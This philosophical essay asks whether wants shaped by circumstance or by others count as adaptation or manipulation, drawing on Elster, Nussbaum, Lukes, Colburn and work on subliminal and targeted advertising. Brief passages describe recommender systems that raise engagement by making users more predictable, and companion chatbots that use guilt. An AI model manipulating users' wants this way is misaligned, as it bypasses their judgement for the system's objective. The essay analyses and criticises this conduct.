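# Manipulation or adaptation? How to judge wants that an optimizing system has deliberately shaped

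## The fox and the grapes: adaptation with nobody behind it

In adaptive preference formation, people stop wanting what they cannot have, without deciding to stop. A preference, or want, is a disposition to rank or choose one option over another; the word covers desires in general, but not beliefs. The standard illustration is Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes, in which a hungry fox jumps for grapes high on a vine, misses, declares them sour and walks away.

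The usual name for the phenomenon, adaptive preference, comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, whose *Sour Grapes* (1983) remains the starting point for most discussion of it. An earlier version of the title chapter appeared in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). In Elster's sense, an adaptive preference is one that a person has because other options are, or seem, out of reach. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), the philosopher Ben Colburn restates this as a point about explanation: the want is explained by the person's belief that other options are closed, rather than by anything good about the option that is left.

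The fable fits the definition only roughly, as Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book. The fox falsely believes that the grapes are sour, but an adaptive preference requires no false belief. A fox could know that the grapes are sweet and still lose his appetite for them, and this is the case that matters for Elster's argument.

### The problem for utilitarianism

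In their introduction, Sen and Williams describe utilitarianism as the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences, and that consequences are judged by welfare, often understood as people getting what they prefer. Suppose somebody fences off the vine. By this measure the fence does the fox no harm, since he no longer wants the grapes. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he would never get them. Elster finds it hard to see how indifference that results from the fox's exclusion could also justify excluding him.

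Holton separates two complaints. One is that the theory gives no guidance, because if wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them. The other is that the theory gives the wrong answer, because the fox would have done better with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

Elster's example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Call the country before industrialisation *x*, the country after it *y*, and a possible country in which more people share the benefits *z*. People in *x* prefer it to both *y* and *z*. People in *y* have acquired new wants, and they prefer *z* to *y* and *y* to *x*. Elster stipulates that total satisfaction is greater in *x*, measured by the old wants, than in *y*, measured by the new ones, because industrial life has raised people's wants faster than it has met them. A utilitarian who uses only rankings has no basis for choosing between the two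 that conflict, while one who adds up satisfaction has to recommend staying in *x*.

Elster finds this answer unacceptable because it counts even the smallest loss of welfare as more important than any gain in autonomy, which roughly means deciding for yourself what is worth wanting and living by that decision. By the same reasoning, a government could deal with discontent by handing out tranquillisers. He concludes that "ethics needs history", meaning that even when two people report the same wants and contentment, we still have to ask how each came to have those wants.

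Brian Barry, a political philosopher who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, thought the arithmetic was too hasty. If we count satisfied wants instead of the absence of frustrated ones, a person with many wants and some disappointments may score higher, and *y* may rank above *x*. Barry also asked what is wrong with adaptation. Most people acquire a taste for what they can get and lose the taste for what they cannot, and he saw no reason to call this irrational rather than lucky. He suggested that the fox's fault, if it has one, is self-delusion. La Fontaine's version of the fable, which Elster prints at the head of the chapter (*Sour grapes* (2016), in the reissue), ends with a similar thought, as the poet wonders whether the fox did better this way than by complaining.

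Barry's objection counts against the broad claim that every adaptive preference is defective. It is weaker against the narrower claim that whoever put up the fence cannot use the fox's contentment to defend the fence. The narrower claim is about what a want can justify, and it holds even if the fox is better off for having changed.

### What adaptation is not

Much of Elster's chapter contrasts adaptation with related processes, and these contrasts are more useful here than the definition alone. One such process is learning. Suppose a farm labourer who preferred the countryside moves to the city and comes to prefer city life. He may have learned something about cities, or he may only have got used to his new situation. Elster's test is to imagine sending him back. If he would come to prefer the countryside again, the change was adaptation, since a preference based on experience would normally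 last. The test is rough because, as Elster notes, wants produced by addiction, a separate mechanism, can also be hard to reverse.

In precommitment, people restrict their options because of what they already want, whereas the fox's wants changed because his options were restricted. A couple who want to stay together, for example, may marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Precommitment can also turn into adaptation, since a couple who bound themselves out of love may later stay fond of each other only because they are bound.

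Wishful thinking changes how people see the facts but not what they want. In Elster's example, an employee who misses a promotion can tell himself that his superiors are afraid of his talent, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job is not worth having, which is sour grapes. He can also rearrange his life to enjoy the leisure that a humbler job allows. Elster calls this character planning, which means deliberately reshaping one's wants to suit one's circumstances.

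The contrast with character planning has caused the most trouble. The Stoics and the Buddhists recommended character planning, and Elster regards it as compatible with autonomy. Yet from outside it may look exactly like adaptation, since both leave a person wanting what is available. Elster mentions some symptoms of adaptation. It tends to overshoot, leaving people meeker than their situation requires, and it usually works by disparaging what is out of reach, whereas a planner tries to see more good in what is at hand. But he says the real difference lies in the process. A planner acts on a desire about his own desires, while in the fox a drive changes his desires without his awareness.

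Colburn argues that Elster distinguishes adaptation from planning in three ways that do not coincide. The first is that adaptation is causal, but presumably planning is too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but that would include far too many wants, because hardly anyone consciously sets out to become hungry or sleepy and nobody thinks worse of those wants. The third is that in planning, a meta-preference, or a preference about which preferences to have, shapes the lower ones. Colburn challenges this with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's case of a wife brought up to think that she ought to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wants not to have such disobedient wants. If the higher want wins, it is not at all obvious that she has become more autonomous. Colburn's own solution relies on covert influence, which explains a want only as long as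 the person is unaware of the influence.

Elster offers one formal test. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be two sets of available options, and let *P*₁ and *P*₂ stand for "is strictly preferred to" under the wants that each set induces. The wants pass as autonomous only if there is no pair of options *x* and *y* for which *x P*₁ *y* and *y P*₂ *x*. When the options change, a strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a strict preference, but a strict preference may not reverse. When the fox gives up on grapes, for example, he has no reason to reverse his ranking of raspberries and strawberries. In Elster's grimmer example, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside, he would rather be a guard than anything else, even free. Elster proposes the condition tentatively. It can expose some suspect changes, but it cannot show who or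 what caused them.

Elster gives little space to manipulation by other people. He writes that adaptation is endogenous, meaning that it arises within the person, while in manipulation somebody else deliberately shapes the person's wants. He thinks deliberate manipulation is easy to judge morally, since one can condemn it on grounds of autonomy alone, and he mainly wants to dispute the political theorist Steven Lukes's suggestion that rulers exercise power in this way.

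The contrast between inside and outside is less secure than it looks. Elster's later essay *The Market and the Forum* lists adaptation among processes in which the source of change is "not in the person, but outside him". The two statements are compatible if the obstacle is outside and the easing of frustration is inside. But a manipulated person also has an outside cause and an inside response, so location cannot separate the two cases. A better candidate is whether the outside cause is there to change what the person wants. The vine does not hang high in order to put the fox off grapes, and nobody chose its height with his appetite in mind.

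### When something gains from the change

Manipulation, as philosophers now mostly discuss it, is influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion and that works by bypassing or misusing a person's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) introduces it with an example. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He gives her his reasons, and when they don't persuade her, he makes her feel guilty about her plan. He has neither forced nor persuaded her, and most people would call this a guilt trip, a familiar form of manipulation.

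Agreement does not extend beyond such examples. Some philosophers think manipulation is essentially bypassing reason, some think it is trickery, some think pressure is enough, and a minority doubt that it has a definition. It cannot simply be defined as all influence between force and rational persuasion, because then a person who dresses well for an interview would be manipulating the panel.

Irving is a person with a plan, but many influences on people's wants now come from optimizers of another sort. An optimizer is a person, organisation or system that selects its actions by how well they score on some measure, and its objective is the measure that its makers built or trained it to raise. A video service that chooses each clip by the predicted number of clicks is an optimizer, and clicks are its objective. If some users become easier to please or predict after a few weeks of a certain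 kind of clip, showing them that kind of clip raises the score, even if the software has no opinion about what they should enjoy.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes this as an incentive to influence. Its example is recommender systems, the software that selects what people see online, which could gain engagement by making users' behaviour more predictable. The incentive depends on the system's power, since changing people is seldom a worthwhile way to raise its score if it can barely affect them, but often is if it can affect them easily. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) connects the point to Elster's problem by arguing that once the optimizing system helps produce people's preferences, satisfying those preferences is weak evidence that people are flourishing. Unlike the fence that keeps the fox from the grapes, such a system can benefit when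 wants change.

Nobody gains by changing the fox's wants, but someone may well gain by changing the wants of a person who uses a system that optimizes for clicks. The remaining cases are meant to help decide whether that difference is enough to make "manipulation" a better diagnosis than "adaptation".

There is some reason to doubt that "adaptation" is the right word. In his chapter for Sen and Williams, Elster argues that if a person wants to do something, is free to do it, is free not to do it, and knows all this, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. Someone scrolling through a feed can usually put the phone down, so by this test the taste for the feed is not an adaptive preference, though Elster adds that some other disreputable mechanism may have produced such a want. The test is less clear when a service hides alternatives or makes leaving painful, because people can also adapt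 their wants to options that only seem closed.

Cases differ in intent, objective and concealment. Intent means aiming at a result, rather than just causing, foreseeing or risking it. Irving has intent, but people dispute whether software can have it, or needs it. The objective matters because it can reward a change in someone's wants even when nobody aimed at that change. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adjust to their users, argues that the problem starts at the design stage, because makers who set engagement or compliance as the goal put influence ahead of the user's interest. Concealment covers both influence that people fail to notice and influence that would stop working if they noticed it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* uses a similar list and adds harm, which has more to do with how serious a case is than with which mechanism is at work.

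Whether we call a change in someone's wants adaptation or manipulation affects whom we blame and what remedy we choose. If the fox has merely adapted, there may be nobody to blame, and the obvious remedy is a ladder. With the grapes in reach he may discover that he wants them after all, which is what Elster calls release from adaptation. New options help much less when an optimizer is still shaping someone's wants, because it can also shape how much they want those options. The remedy then has to change the optimizer's objective or restrict how it pursues that objective. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a restriction of this kind, in which people's meta-preferences limit how far a system may shift what they want while it tries to serve them. Blame also shifts towards whoever chose the objective or kept it after seeing its effects. Ordinary performance figures may not reveal the problem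 to them because, as *Responsible Personalisation* points out, a system that manipulates its users into staying longer will score well on engagement.

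## Contented subordinates: adaptation that suits those in power

When people stop wanting what their society denies them, employers, husbands and governments often benefit, because they face fewer demands and can cite the lack of complaints as evidence that nothing is wrong. The economist Amartya Sen used such cases to argue against judging how well people live by how satisfied they are. One of his examples, which Steven Lukes retells in *Power: A Radical View* (1974, second edition 2005), is a health survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after the great famine there. Women's health and nutrition were considerably worse than men's, yet only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers. When asked about indifferent health alone, 45.6 per cent of the widowers said yes and none of the widows did.

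The survey recorded answers, which are not the same as wants. Some widows may have come to expect less of their bodies, and others may have thought it wrong to complain to an official. Sen's point holds in both cases, because a government that relied on those answers would have sent its doctors to the men.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Indian women who accepted conditions she considers unjust. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She did not protest, and she saw nothing wrong with her husband spending his earnings on himself while she supported the children. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with.

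Two critics doubt that these women's wants changed at all. Hugh Breakey points out in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) that Vasanti hated the abuse and had only come to accept it, which he calls resignation. H. E. Baber argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) that Jayamma would eagerly take a better job if offered one. She has stopped yearning for it because yearning is unpleasant and useless, but her preference has not changed. Elster would describe the same behaviour as release from adaptation, so seeing Jayamma take a better job would not settle the dispute. Her employer gains from her silence whether she has stopped wanting a better job or only stopped hoping for one.

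### Does the benefit explain the contentment?

Lukes distinguishes three ways of looking for power. The first is to watch open disputes and see who wins. The second is to look for grievances that someone keeps off the agenda. Lukes argues that both miss people who have no grievance because power has shaped what they want, so the third is to look for that shaping. He calls such shaping the "supreme exercise of power" and thinks it the most effective kind because it prevents conflict from arising. It can work through schools, the mass media and control of information. If we treat every absence of grievance as genuine agreement, he says, we rule out manipulated agreement by definition.

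In his 1982 essay, Elster replies that this claim is ambiguous. Lukes may mean that rulers deliberately produce resignation in their subjects, or that the resignation occurs because it is useful to the rulers. Elster rejects both. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne's study of authority in the ancient world, he argues that rulers cannot deliberately instil attitudes that serve them, just as nobody can make another person spontaneous by ordering it. Such attitudes arise only as by-products of what rulers do for other reasons. Rulers do benefit when their subjects want little, but the subjects resign themselves because they would find constant frustration intolerable.

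Lukes replies in his second edition, accepting that the passage was ambiguous and that claims of manipulation need evidence. But he sees no reason why people could not instil resignation on purpose, and he adds that power can shape wants without anyone intending it.

The by-product argument works best against commands. A king who orders his subjects to revere him may get only a show of reverence, but he need not give the order if he controls the schools. Lukes quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that men wanted women's sentiments as well as their obedience, and "turned the whole force of education" to that end. In Mill's account, a wife depended on her husband for every privilege and pleasure, so girls grew up aiming to attract men, and men could then encourage meekness by presenting it as part of being attractive. This is one man's account of a whole society,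 and it does not identify anyone who made such a plan. It does suggest looking for evidence in what parents, clergymen and teachers said they were trying to achieve.

Elster is more convincing about usefulness. Umbrella sellers gain from rain without causing it, and rulers may likewise gain from resignation without causing it. The benefit helps explain the resignation only if something connects it to the cause. That connection could be an intention, where somebody set out to produce the resignation and succeeded, or a feedback, where the arrangement persists because it makes people content.

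Suppose a kiln bans women from skilled work, and the women lose interest in that work, which spares the kiln a dispute. This is only luck for the kiln unless the women's loss of interest also helps keep the ban in place. It does if the kiln would have dropped the ban had the women kept protesting. There is then a feedback: the ban persists partly because it makes women stop wanting skilled work, even if nobody at the kiln has noticed. Accounts of ideology often leave out this last link, from the women's resignation back to the ban, though one could check it by finding out whether kilns where women did protest changed their rules. Elster's explanation of each woman's resignation, that it spares her frustration, still holds. The feedback explains why the conditions that produce the resignation last.

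Lukes himself wants an account of how such a process works. He discusses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who describes professors choosing colleagues by the same standards they use to judge students, so that the profession reproduces itself without a plan. Lukes finds the descriptions rich, but he agrees with Elster that Bourdieu's talk of "unconscious strategies" explains little. The explanatory condition, one proposed requirement for manipulation, involves a broadly similar connection, since it requires that the influence occur partly because of the effect it tends to have on people.

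### Removing an option so that people stop wanting it

Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher of liberty, objected to defining freedom as the satisfaction of desires, because he could then make people free by conditioning them to lose a desire that he had decided not to satisfy. Elster, who quotes him, agrees that this would be manipulation. Elster also says that people adapt their wants more easily when they have few options, so a manipulator may be able to change what people want just by removing an option and waiting, without any special conditioning technique.

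Imagine two kiln owners who each stop training women for skilled work. The first wants to save money. The second wants the women to lose interest in skilled jobs so that they will stop asking for skilled wages. In both kilns, the women find that they can't get skilled jobs, feel frustrated for a while, and then stop caring. However closely we examined the women's minds, we could not tell which owner they worked for.

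At the second kiln, the women's wants changed through adaptation, which the owner set off to manipulate them. He closed the training on his authority alone, but he neither forced the women to lose interest in it nor gave them a reason to. He relied on the tendency of frustrated people to want less, which operates without their judgement. The change can therefore be both adaptation and manipulation. Elster's contrast between inside and outside causes does not rule this out, since a single change of wants can have both.

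The second owner's plan could backfire. Some people have what Elster calls counteradaptive wants, which grow stronger because they can't be satisfied. If the women learned why the training had stopped, they might start asking for it again. But people can adapt to losing an option without knowing why they lost it, so the plan is not necessarily self-defeating, as an order to be spontaneous is. A government relies on the same mechanism when it bans smoking in pubs partly in the hope that people will lose the taste for it. Yet it can announce this hope in Parliament, and "manipulation" seems a much less natural word for what it does. Removing an option in order to change people's wants may therefore not be enough to count as manipulation, even though that aim is the difference between the two kilns.

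Both owners are responsible for denying women the training, but the second is also responsible for the change in the women's wants. To show that he is responsible for that change, an investigator would have to look at his letters and later conduct, for instance whether he closed the next route into skilled work when women found one.

### Wants that survive reflection

None of this makes adaptation bad in itself. Breakey defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which a person gives up a desire because it does not make her happier in her situation. Unlike Aesop's fox, she does not decide that the thing is worthless. She avoids disappointment, anxiety about things outside her control and the effort of pursuing what she will not get. Adults who no longer wish they could fly have adapted in this way, and Nussbaum agrees that they are better off.

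Breakey adds a reason drawn from the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who taught that whoever can grant or withhold what you want is your master, and that you escape him by giving up such wants. An employee who does not care about promotion, for example, is hard to bribe with one. This counts against assuming that adaptation always serves the powerful, although an employee who has stopped wanting a fair wage does not threaten the employer's profits.

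If some adaptation is reasonable, we need a way to recognise it. Breakey reports the philosopher Donald Bruckner's proposal that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it. How she acquired the want does not matter, as long as she could keep it autonomously. Breakey gives an example that makes this appealing. When Amy was a child, her parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now an adult, free of them, and she loves the game. Taking tennis away from her would harm her, whatever we think of her parents.

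The test does worse with a case Colburn borrows from Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife's upbringing makes her disapprove of her own reluctance to wash the dishes. Suppose this disapproval leads her to wash them willingly. If she then examines her willingness, she will judge it by her idea of a good wife and endorse it. But the upbringing that made her obedient also gave her that idea. Amy's parents shaped her love of tennis, but nothing in the example suggests that they also shaped her standards for deciding whether tennis is worth loving.

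We could strengthen the test by requiring the wife to know how she came by both the want and the standard. This would help if she recoiled on finding out, but she may already know that her parents raised her to obey, and feel grateful to them for it. We could instead ask her to judge with full information about every life she might have led, but then hardly anyone's wants would pass. The test is therefore more reliable when a person rejects a want than when she endorses it. If she rejects it on reflection, something has probably gone wrong. Her endorsement is some evidence in the want's favour, but that evidence is weaker the more control other people have had over the standards she reflects with.

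Endorsement is even harder to interpret when a person has changed over time, because we can only ask her as she is now. According to *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018), the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good for her from another, because an experience may change her so much that what she prefers now suits her better than the alternatives would.

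Breakey thinks adapted wants, even those that pass Bruckner's test, should count when we ask what a person consents to, but give little reason to distribute opportunities to others in the same way. A woman may reasonably decide against a career in a society that makes careers miserable for women, but her situation cannot support the conclusion that paid work is wrong for all women, including her daughters. Similarly, a woman's indifference to training at the kilns is a reason not to push her into it, but no reason to keep the training closed.

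### Widening options without overriding people

In *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns summarises a 2011 book by the philosopher Serene Khader, who includes a standard of well-being in her definition of an adaptive preference. Such a preference is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we do not think she would have formed it in good ones. This definition covers the obedient wife, whatever she says on reflection. It also requires outsiders to judge how other people are living, and Khader warns of three mistakes they can make. They may treat a lack of options as a fault in someone's psychology. They may overlook a trade-off, as in Baber's example of a woman who stays with a violent husband because she would otherwise be homeless. Or they may fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar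 culture or class.

Researchers also disagree about how common adaptation is. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of people born in Britain in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds stayed in full-time education, even among those who could have stayed. David Clark reviewed work on poorer countries and found only limited support for the idea that adaptation is widespread.

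Given this uncertainty, widening people's options is the safest remedy to try first, because it does not depend on getting the diagnosis right. If Jayamma has wanted a better job all along, she can take one. If she has stopped wanting one, the want may come back, and if it does not, nobody has forced her to change jobs. Baber favours this remedy because it lets people take what they already wanted. Nussbaum's version is a list of things that everyone should be able to do, and people choose whether to do them. The remedy has a limit, since some of Burchardt's teenagers could have stayed on in education but their history still seems to have steered them away from it.

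Having more options can also make people less satisfied. A study of American soldiers in the 1940s found that they were more frustrated about promotion in the services where their chances of it were better. Elster suggests that better prospects may have freed those soldiers from adapting their wants to what they could get, though others attribute the frustration to inflated expectations. Nussbaum saw something similar in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, where malnourished women without a reliable supply of clean water had apparently felt no anger about their situation. After a government programme to raise their awareness, they began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor, so the programme had made them worse off if welfare is measured by contentment.

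Where new options are not enough, Khader recommends deliberation. An aid worker who suspects that people have adapted their wants should first ask them how those wants affect their lives, and then look with them for a strategy for change. This respects people's judgement, but it does nothing about an employer who is still shaping their wants. At the second kiln, reopening the training would help little if the owner could close it again as soon as women became ambitious. He would have to lose either his control over the training or his profit from their indifference.

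Critics ask whether awareness programmes are themselves a form of brainwashing. Nussbaum replies that the women in Andhra Pradesh are happy with the improvements and would not go back. That is some evidence, but the obedient wife might say the same about her upbringing. Baber's view that the women needed information about their options, so that they could act on preferences they already had, provides a better defence. Like the second kiln owner, the programme's organisers set out to change what the women demanded, but the organisers could have explained their purpose to the women without spoiling the result.

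## Subliminal ice-cream adverts: whether concealment marks manipulation

In *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), the philosopher Roger Crisp describes a New Jersey cinema that flashed ice-cream adverts onto the screen during films, too briefly for anyone to notice. The cinema reported a dramatic rise in sales during the intermissions. Customers could have walked past the ice cream, but Crisp argues that they never really decided to buy it. The cinema's method seems to depend on people not knowing about it, unlike the awareness programme in Andhra Pradesh.

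The ice-cream case probably never happened. In the 1950s an advertising man, James Vicary, claimed to have sold more refreshments by flashing "Drink Coke" and "Eat Popcorn" during films, but *Given a warning, we can shield ourselves from subliminal messages* (Jarrett, 2013) recounts that this was a hoax. According to *How Advertisers Seduce Our Subconscious* (Heath, 2016), the claims about ice cream and Coke in Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) were also based on a hoax. The case is still a useful thought experiment because the cinema neither pressured its customers nor lied to them about ice cream, so if it did something wrong, the obvious explanation is that it concealed the adverts.

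Crisp thinks ordinary adverts often work in a similar way. In his example, advertisers link a cosmetic called Pongo Peach to people's unconscious desire for adventure. A customer may say she buys it to look good, when she really buys it because of that link. Crisp points out that the advertisers could hardly tell people with a taste for adventure to use this cosmetic, though the same pitch might sell a course in mountain climbing. He contrasts this with an advert for a clothes sale that leads him to buy a jacket. The advert partly causes his desire, but he wants the jacket for its colour, style and material.

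If Crisp is right, the customer may also be less responsible for what she buys. In *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*, the introduction to a set of essays that includes Crisp's, Vaidya considers a buyer who knows that a hair product may pollute the environment. She is partly to blame for the pollution if she chooses the product freely, but she can argue that she is not if an advert overrode her judgement.

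### Colburn's test

Colburn uses both of Crisp's cases to explain what it takes to decide for yourself what is worth wanting. The first of his two conditions, endorsement, is that if you reflected on what to pursue in life, you would judge some things to be valuable. You don't need to have actually reflected. Colburn imagines a gifted geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without ever weighing it against music. She meets the condition because she could have explained her choice if someone had asked.

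The other condition, independence, is that nothing interferes with this reflection in a way that stops the decision from being your own. Outside influences shape everyone's values, so it is hard to say which ones interfere. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had listed hypnosis, subliminal influence and similar methods, but he had no general account of what was wrong with them. Colburn argues that they are covert. An influence on a want is covert if it explains the want only while the person does not know about it.

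A woman in the audience leaves her seat wanting ice cream. She thinks she wants it because ice cream is nice, but an observer knows she wants it because of the adverts. If somebody tells her, she may find her own reasons for having an ice cream, or she may disown the desire, which then becomes an unwanted craving. Either way, she no longer has a preference that she sincerely holds only because of the adverts. Her desire need not weaken. Crisp thought the New Jersey audience would probably have gone on craving ice cream after learning the truth, but would no longer have accepted the craving and would have resented the cinema's manipulation.

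This test is stricter than asking whether an influence is unconscious. Hunger, for example, has an unconscious cause but not a covert one, because a man who learns which hormones make him hungry still wants his lunch, and the hormones still explain why. Crisp draws a similar line between education and brainwashing. A student can accept that she holds a belief because of her education and still hold it, but a victim of brainwashing could not keep her belief once she accepted where it really came from.

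The test also separates adaptation from character planning. Someone who trains herself to want less because she cannot have more knows why her wants are changing, and this knowledge does not undermine the explanation. Colburn allows that if open effort fails, she could turn to an expert in covert methods, much as a smoker might pay a hypnotist to put him off cigarettes. The hypnotist's technique may work only if the smoker doesn't notice it, but the smoker made the decision that matters.

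Pongo Peach is a less clear case. Colburn assumes that the link with adventure is too silly to survive scrutiny. But Robert Arrington, the philosopher Crisp was answering, thought that customers buy a feeling along with the product, and that Pongo Peach may really make its wearer feel adventurous. A customer who wants that feeling can recognise the link and still buy the cosmetic because of it. The same advert may therefore influence one customer covertly and another openly.

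A want can pass the test without being autonomous, and Colburn does not claim otherwise. Friedman's obedient wife wants to obey, and that want passes if she knows that her upbringing caused it and is glad that it did.

### Why the fox fails the test too

The fox says he is indifferent to the grapes because they are sour, but an observer would say it is because he cannot reach them. If the fox realised that he thinks them sour only because they are out of reach, he could no longer give their sourness as his reason. Colburn concludes that the influence on the fox is covert, and that adaptation is always covert.

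"Always" may be too strong. Holton's fox, who knows that the grapes are sweet but has lost his appetite, might learn why he lost it and still not want them. A woman at the kilns might say that she stopped caring about skilled work because she was never going to get any, and still not care. Neither of them planned to change, but the explanation would still hold once they knew it. Colburn could reply that they now have new reasons for their indifference, such as avoiding frustration, but they may be indifferent without any such reason.

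Even if we confine the test to Aesop's fox, it gives him and the cinema audience the same result. Both have a sincere preference whose explanation depends on their ignorance, so both lack independence. The two cases have covertness in common, so it cannot show which is adaptation and which is manipulation. Nor could it distinguish between the two kiln owners, since the women's wants changed in the same way at both kilns. The test concerns only the relation between a person's want and her own knowledge, not whether anyone else was trying to change the want or hide something.

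### Hiding on purpose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a description of manipulation by Alan Strudler that is almost the same as Colburn's test. Strudler writes that manipulation changes behaviour by a series of steps whose "desired effect" depends on the person's not knowing about them. The word "desired" is the important addition because it separates the adverts, which somebody wanted to make the audience buy ice cream, from the case of the fox, who stopped wanting grapes without anyone intending it.

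Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum developed an influential version of this idea in 2019. They define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The manipulator typically exploits a weakness in how people make decisions, such as their guilt or their tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind.

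On this view, the cinema manipulates its audience, but the vine does not manipulate the fox. The view also fits the kiln case, where the owner who stops the training to dampen the women's ambitions manipulates them if he hides his purpose. A government that announces its hope that a smoking ban will change people's tastes does not manipulate them. The view has this advantage over Colburn's test because it requires an intention as well as concealment.

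"Hidden" is a looser term than "covert", however. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe a woman who loves martinis but worries about her weight. Her friends share articles online about the calories in alcohol, knowing that she will probably see them, and she decides not to drink that evening. They say she was manipulated because she did not know about her friends' plan. But the calories might still put her off if she found out, so the friends' influence, though hidden, need not have depended on her ignorance, as Colburn's test requires it to.

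### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, because it often persists when people can see what is going on. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike considers dangerous. He tells her repeatedly that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. Mike doesn't need to hide anything for this to work, and companion chatbots can use guilt just as openly.

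Another of Klenk's cases is closer to the cinema case because it involves a change in what someone wants. Zaire, who works in online marketing, is an expert on targeted adverts. She has no plans to have children, but as her thirtieth birthday approaches she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why they appear and does her best to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision. If this is manipulation, her expertise did not prevent it.

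Klenk also objects to what the hidden-influence view implies. Suppose a car salesman plays on a customer's pride by asking him to imagine what his colleagues will think of the car. On the hidden-influence view, this is manipulation only if the customer fails to see through it. The salesman does the same thing either way, so whether he manipulated the customer could depend on a lucky discovery. Klenk adds that the view may make victims seem at fault for failing to notice, and may encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

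Defenders could reply that trying to hide an influence is enough to make it manipulative. The salesman then manipulates both customers, because he tried to hide what he was doing from both. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject this option because they hold that manipulation has to succeed. Defenders could instead distinguish between acting manipulatively and manipulating someone. A poisoner whose intended victim pours away the drink has done something terrible but has not poisoned anyone, and the salesman's failed pitch may be wrong in a similar way. Klenk has some sympathy for this distinction, though he thinks the hidden-influence view was meant to describe the manipulator's behaviour. The distinction seems to me a good answer to the problem of luck, but it does not help with Mike, who neither hides his influence nor tries to.

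Another reply is that only the intention has to be hidden, not the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes one version of this view to Radim Belohrad, who holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones. It attributes another to Gregory Whitfield, who requires only that manipulators be able to deny their intentions. Mike could perhaps say that he was just telling Janice how he felt. But a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide what he wants, and many people would still call the nagging manipulative.

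Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum go further and deny that open cases are manipulation at all. On their view, if Janice could not resist the guilt, Mike coerced her, and if she could, she gave in to a bad reason. This keeps the definition simple, but neither description fits very well. Mike did not threaten Janice, and she may have cancelled without ever judging that his fears were a good reason to stay at home. Zaire's case is even harder to describe as force or persuasion, since the adverts neither threaten her nor give her a reason to have a child.

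Klenk's examples therefore count heavily against treating concealment as necessary for manipulation, even if we reject his own proposal that manipulation is influence that is careless about revealing reasons. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jongepier and Klenk more plausibly list opacity among the "aggravating factors" of manipulative technology. Concealment makes manipulation worse because it deprives people of the chance to object or to discount the influence, a chance that Zaire has, even if it does her little good.

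### When telling people helps

Disclosure is the natural remedy for concealment, and in at least one experiment it worked. Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues (2013), in *Warning*, tested whether people could protect themselves from subliminal adverts if they knew about them. In the main study, as Jarrett describes it, 173 students watched a screen that showed some of them the name of a drink, 7-Up or Nestea, for 17 milliseconds. The researchers had warned half of those students that they would see a subliminal message and that it could affect their behaviour. All the students then made a hypothetical choice between the two drinks. Thirsty students tended to choose the brand they had just been shown, unless they had been warned.

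In a second study, warning students after they had been shown the brand name worked as well as warning them beforehand. This suggests that the students still registered the name, but that the warning changed how they responded to the thought it prompted. The researchers suspect that the warning made them more cautious. The result counts somewhat against Crisp's guess that customers would probably have bought the ice cream even after learning about the adverts. But the students were choosing between two soft drinks they would not have to pay for, moments after an obviously relevant warning, and nobody knows how long its effect would have lasted.

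Other influences can persist even when people are warned about them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies of warnings on political adverts tailored to the viewer's personality. The tailored adverts remained more persuasive despite the warnings, possibly because they don't depend on the viewer's ignorance. A message that suits an anxious person's temperament may still appeal to her when she knows why she received it.

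How a warning is presented may matter too. Trendel, Mazodier and Vohs (2018) studied product recall notices and warnings about misleading adverts. Plain text could change people's stated opinions about as much as pictures or vivid descriptions did, but it changed their implicit attitudes less. Implicit attitudes are automatic associations that people may not report when asked. A plain printed notice might therefore convince a Pongo Peach customer that the cosmetic has nothing to do with adventure, but leave her with a faint sense of adventure whenever she sees the bottle.

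When a want persists after someone learns what caused it, it matters whether they accept it. The woman who decides she would like an ice cream anyway has little reason to complain about the ice cream, though she may still object to what the cinema did. If she rejects the craving but cannot get rid of it, learning about the adverts has given her a reason not to buy but has not made the craving easier to resist. She would have been better off if the cinema had never shown the adverts.

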